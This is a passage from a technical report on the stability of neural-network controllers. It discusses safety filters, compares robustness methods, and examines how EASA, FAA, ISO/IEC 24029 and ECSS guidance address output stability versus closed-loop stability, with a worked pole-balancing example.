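A filter ensures safety but not stability. If the policy always outputs zero, a pole that starts at 1 degree tilts further until it reaches 4 degrees, and the filter then holds it there forever.

The filter can make the action more sensitive to reading errors than the policy's own output is. When the filter holds the pole at the boundary, it applies u = 4 − 1.2x, so a reading error of 0.1 shifts the action by 0.12. This happens even with the policy that always outputs zero, whose output doesn't depend on the readings.

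A safety filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one can also make the applied action jump. Suppose a car must steer at least 10 degrees to either side to miss an obstacle straight ahead. The filter changes a policy output of 0.1 degrees left to 10 degrees left, and an output of 0.1 degrees right to 10 degrees right. A change of 0.2 degrees in the policy's output therefore changes the applied steering by 20 degrees, and a Lipschitz limit on the network can't prevent this.

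Cruder filters make the action jump more often. Suppose a filter leaves the policy's action unchanged until the next tilt would exceed 4 degrees, then applies full motor power. With a policy that always outputs zero, the tilt goes from 3.4 degrees to 3.1, 3.7, 3.4 and 3.1, while the action keeps switching between −1 and 0. Cao and Furieri, citing 2024 work by Borquez and colleagues, warn that combining filters with simple policies can produce this kind of jitter.

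A related problem is that a controller may need very large actions where actions have little effect. Pauli and Barreau compare their controller with one that applies the smallest action that makes V fall at a chosen rate. If V has to fall by 0.005 and each unit of action lowers it by 0.01, the comparison controller needs an action of 0.5. If each unit lowers V by only 0.001, it needs an action of 5. Pauli and Barreau's controller adds a small constant to the denominator of its correction, which keeps the action from growing without limit. The correction can then be slightly too small, which is one reason their controller needs checking after training.

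The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalties | Training runs that resemble real use | Nothing by itself | Less accurate tracking, tuning |
| Lipschitz-limited network | Nothing about the plant | A limit on how much a reading error can change the action | Slower response, and no learning if the limit is too tight |
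| Adversarial training | The right kind and size of perturbation | Nothing about attacks the search missed | A search for attacks throughout training |
| Stable by construction | A stable or stabilised plant and an accurate model | Stability for any weights | A base controller, and little tolerance of model error at high gain |
| Budgeted updates | The same, plus limits on both gains | Stability after any number of updates | Waiting until the state is small enough |
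| Joint Lyapunov learning | The plant's equations, or their possible terms and good data | Stability in the region that passes the check | Verification after training |
| Safety filter | A model and a set that the actions can keep the system in | The state stays in that set | Computation at every step, possible jumps in the action |

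## What do safety standards ask about the stability of a learned model's output?

Most official documents address whether a model's output stays nearly the same when its input changes slightly. They give much less guidance on what happens when that output controls a machine and so changes the model's next input.

Aviation has the most detailed text. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in teams with them. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA can apply such objectives to a particular project through a special condition, as it did early on with *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022).

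### The aviation agency's definitions

In Issue 02, EASA calls a learning algorithm stable if the model it produces doesn't change much when the training data change. It calls a model f stable if, for inputs x and x′,

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε,

where δ and ε are positive numbers. Inputs closer together than δ must give outputs closer together than ε. The agency asks for evidence of this twice, for the trained model and for the inference model, which is the version that engineers have converted to run on the aircraft's hardware.

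The formula gives no values for δ and ε, and it doesn't specify whether one pair of values is enough or whether some δ must exist for every ε, however small. A policy whose action jumps can pass the one-pair test if the jumps are small compared with ε, but it can't pass the stricter test. The agency probably means the one-pair test, because it tells applicants to define acceptable levels themselves and to choose perturbations that represent real operating conditions. A policy with Lipschitz constant L satisfies the formula for any δ if ε = Lδ.

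These objectives ask for evidence:

| Objective | What the applicant examines | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced data points, noise, wrong labels, a different random start |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Fluctuating inputs, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Adverse conditions, unfamiliar inputs, deliberate attacks |
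| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model | The same as for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model | Adverse conditions and unfamiliar inputs |

The stability checks must cover the whole operational design domain, meaning the range of conditions engineers designed the component for. The checks must include points where the model's function isn't smooth and a policy's action might jump. EASA regards formal proof as promising for the robustness objectives but notes that current methods seem limited to local checks. The agency also won't yet accept a model that keeps learning in operation, so a controller with the budgeted updates from the previous section wouldn't qualify.

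The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also considers the learned component itself. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists six characteristics of a trained model that the FAA has described to industry. One is sensitivity, the change in the output when the input is perturbed. The FAA expects applicants to set a requirement for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets it.

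Early applications are an easy test of this approach. The FAA has worked through one of them, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so a slightly wrong output doesn't directly change the aircraft's motion. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none at the two highest assurance levels, A and B.

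### Have the 2025 and 2026 proposals changed the wording?

EASA has since published two proposals that widen the scope. The first, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026.

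The other proposal is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment from June to 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Both additions make the closed loop more important, because a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually acts on a plant directly, and under advanced automation there may be nobody present to catch a bad action.

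The agency's announcements of the two proposals mention no change to the definition of stability, but short announcements rarely discuss definitions, so this is only weak evidence that the proposals keep the formula. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verified a model's "generalisation and robustness properties", and doesn't list stability separately. Issue 02 summarises its aims in similar terms, so the omission probably doesn't indicate a change.

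### ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks in any industry. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is about formal methods. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. (A note under the second definition has it backwards, describing a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when an input change is informative.)

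Under Part 2, anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs has to state a stability property. This can be a threshold for the variation, or a search for the largest region in which the output is stable. The standard recommends such properties where the expected behaviour is regular. The recommendation therefore doesn't cover correct policies at states where the right action changes abruptly, as it does for the car that could pass an obstacle on either side.

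Part 2 also distinguishes local properties from global ones. A local property concerns small changes around one test sample, so proving it establishes nothing about other samples. A global property covers every possible input. ISO/IEC give aircraft collision avoidance as a case where global properties are practical, because each input has a physical meaning and engineers can state its valid range. A proof about a closed loop usually needs a property that holds globally, or at least over an invariant set, because the plant will visit states outside any test set.

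Part 3 of the series covers statistical methods and was still a draft in December 2025. In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), stability is the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". The draft sets out a procedure:

1. Before design starts, specify the perturbations that the system should withstand, and set thresholds with a written justification. If there is no basis for a threshold yet, set it during development.
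2. During verification, test each perturbation separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations.
3. At deployment, check whether new hardware or coarser arithmetic breaks a threshold.
4. In operation, regularly collect data that represent actual use, and test against the same thresholds again.

Strict invariance is the wrong goal for a feedback policy. A policy that reads only the current tilt can't distinguish a sensor error of 1 degree from a real tilt of 1 degree, so if it doesn't respond to the error, it won't respond to the tilt either. The draft allows developers to specify instead that the output should change, but only within a limit.

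A second difficulty is that the tests in Part 3 run on data sets, so, like open-loop driving tests, they miss the states that the system's own errors would lead to. Step 4 partly compensates for this because data from a system in use include such states, but by then the system is already in service.

One property in Part 2, reachability, does involve the plant. ISO/IEC define it as whether an AI agent can reach a set of states in a given environment. If those are the forbidden states, proving that the agent can't reach them proves safety. Part 2 describes reachability analysis for environments with and without randomness. But the standard covers how to select and apply formal methods, so it offers this analysis as a tool and doesn't require every controller to pass it.

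### The space handbook

The European space handbook, ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), addresses the closed loop most directly. It lists three targets for formal verification: bounds on a network's outputs, robustness to input variation, and robustness of a closed loop driven by a neural network and subject to disturbances and uncertainties. For the closed loop, it recommends semidefinite programming, the kind of matrix optimisation used in several of the stability proofs described earlier.

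The handbook's entry on closed loops is little more than a sentence and a diagram. It does not define a stable loop or specify a margin or the size of the disturbances. For methods, it cites Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang on adversarial examples, and Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas on reachability analysis of neural networks. Both titles concern networks rather than loops. The handbook provides guidance rather than requirements, and it excludes software in category A, the most critical.

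ECSS wrote its guidance because the existing software requirements for space projects suit deterministic control algorithms but not learned ones. ECSS warns that formal verification becomes difficult for any nontrivial network and advises engineers to confirm the results by sampling.

For the complete system, ECSS recommends treating the network as a black box and studying how it interacts with the systems around it. Engineers should derive acceptable performance from the mission's requirements, not only from the model's scores on data. They then list how each part could fail and the consequences. Where the risk is too high, they can surround the network with a "safety cage" that monitors and limits it, much like the safety filters in the previous section.

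This analysis covers the whole system, but a list of failures can miss an unstable loop, because a loop can be unstable without any part having failed. For example, the policies u = −0.11x and u = −0.09x give almost the same action at every small state, but only the first stabilises the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t). An engineer who asks only what happens if the sensor, the network or the motor breaks would miss the instability under the second policy.

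### Who checks the loop?

A limit on how much the output can change is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable loop (see the section on sensitivity). Suppose an applicant chooses δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.002 for this plant. The policy u = −0.3x stabilises the plant but fails the test, because its action can change by almost 0.003. A policy that always outputs zero passes, even though the state then grows by 10 percent a step.

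EASA comes closest to addressing the control loop in two other objectives. In IMP-11, it asks for tests of the inference model after integration, first on its target hardware and then within its subsystem, with representative connections to the sensors and other equipment. In DA-10, it asks for verification of the component's requirements when the component is part of the complete system. EASA considers the established methods for aircraft systems sufficient for this verification.

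The makers of a neural flight controller therefore couldn't skip system tests. But whether those tests cover stability depends on the system's requirements. None of the stability objectives requires a region of attraction, an invariant set or a limit on how far the aircraft may stray from its path.

EASA's research has a similar focus. Its MLEAP project, which published its final report in May 2024, looked for practical ways to meet the concept paper's objectives. One of the three test cases was collision avoidance for drones, where each manoeuvre changes what the system observes next. Even so, the relevant part of the project covered the robustness and stability of the learning algorithm and the model.

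### The case for testing the component

Requirements on the component have practical advantages. A supplier can test a network against a limit on its output before the aircraft exists, and the aircraft's manufacturer can write that limit into a contract. If the network fails the test, engineers know it is the part to fix, whereas a failed flight test might be due to the network, a sensor or a badly chosen delay. Repeating a component test after retraining is much cheaper than repeating a flight test.

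The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been developing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for machine learning in aircraft. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the standard treats the models and the data processing around them as a separate unit for verification and integration. Its first release, then planned for mid-2026, would cover only the lower assurance levels C and D. According to the standard, engineers can check whether the installed model still matches the trained one only after integrating it into the wider system or software, not by testing the component alone.

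For a stable plant with a known gain, the small-gain theorem can be used to prove that a component limit keeps the loop stable. The values of δ and ε then come from the plant. If an applicant chooses them without considering the plant, the limit may not ensure stability.

### How loop-level evidence could work

An engineer can keep the advantages of component testing by deriving the component's requirements from the loop. Suppose that the tilt of the pole x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) must stay between −4 and 4 degrees, and that the sensor is always wrong by less than 0.1 degree. The network then has to meet two requirements:

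- With a correct reading, the next tilt lies between −3.8 and 3.8 degrees, for every tilt from −4 to 4.
- Readings less than 0.1 degree apart give actions less than 0.2 apart, for every reading from −4.1 to 4.1.

The second requirement is EASA's formula with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. A sensor error can then change the next tilt by less than 0.2 degrees, and the first requirement leaves a margin of exactly 0.2 degrees. Together, the two requirements keep the pole within its limits forever, whatever the pattern of sensor errors. A supplier can check both without a pole. A policy that always outputs zero meets the second requirement but fails the first, because it would let a tilt of 4 degrees grow to 4.8 degrees at the next step.

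The numbers apply only to this pole. If a pole tips too fast for its motor, no network can meet the requirements derived for it. The network's supplier therefore needs to know which plant the requirements came from, and the manufacturer has to derive them again if the plant changes.

This approach would fit into the existing process. Under LM-10, EASA already asks applicants to verify the requirements assigned to the component, as far as they can on the trained model. EASA also lists latency and worst-case computing time among the requirements to record for the hardware. Limits for these can also be derived from the control loop, using the longest delay at which it stays stable.

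Some evidence has to come from running the full control loop, first in simulation and then on hardware. These tests should measure how far the state strays from its target and how long it takes to recover, rather than how much the action changes. They should also include persistent errors, since a constant sensor error can push the state much further off target than random errors of the same size. EASA's formula can't distinguish the two because it compares two inputs at a single moment. Where a good model of the plant exists, the proof methods described earlier can extend the results to untested states and disturbances.

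*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes a method for organising this evidence, AMLAS-RL, which adapts an existing framework for machine learning in autonomous systems. Engineers work through six stages, from defining the safety scope to deployment, to build an assurance argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. The method explicitly accounts for the feedback between states and actions. For the pole, the top claim could be that the tilt never exceeds 4 degrees while the sensor error stays below 0.1. The evidence for it would be the supplier's two checks and measurements showing that the real pole and sensor behave as the calculation assumes.
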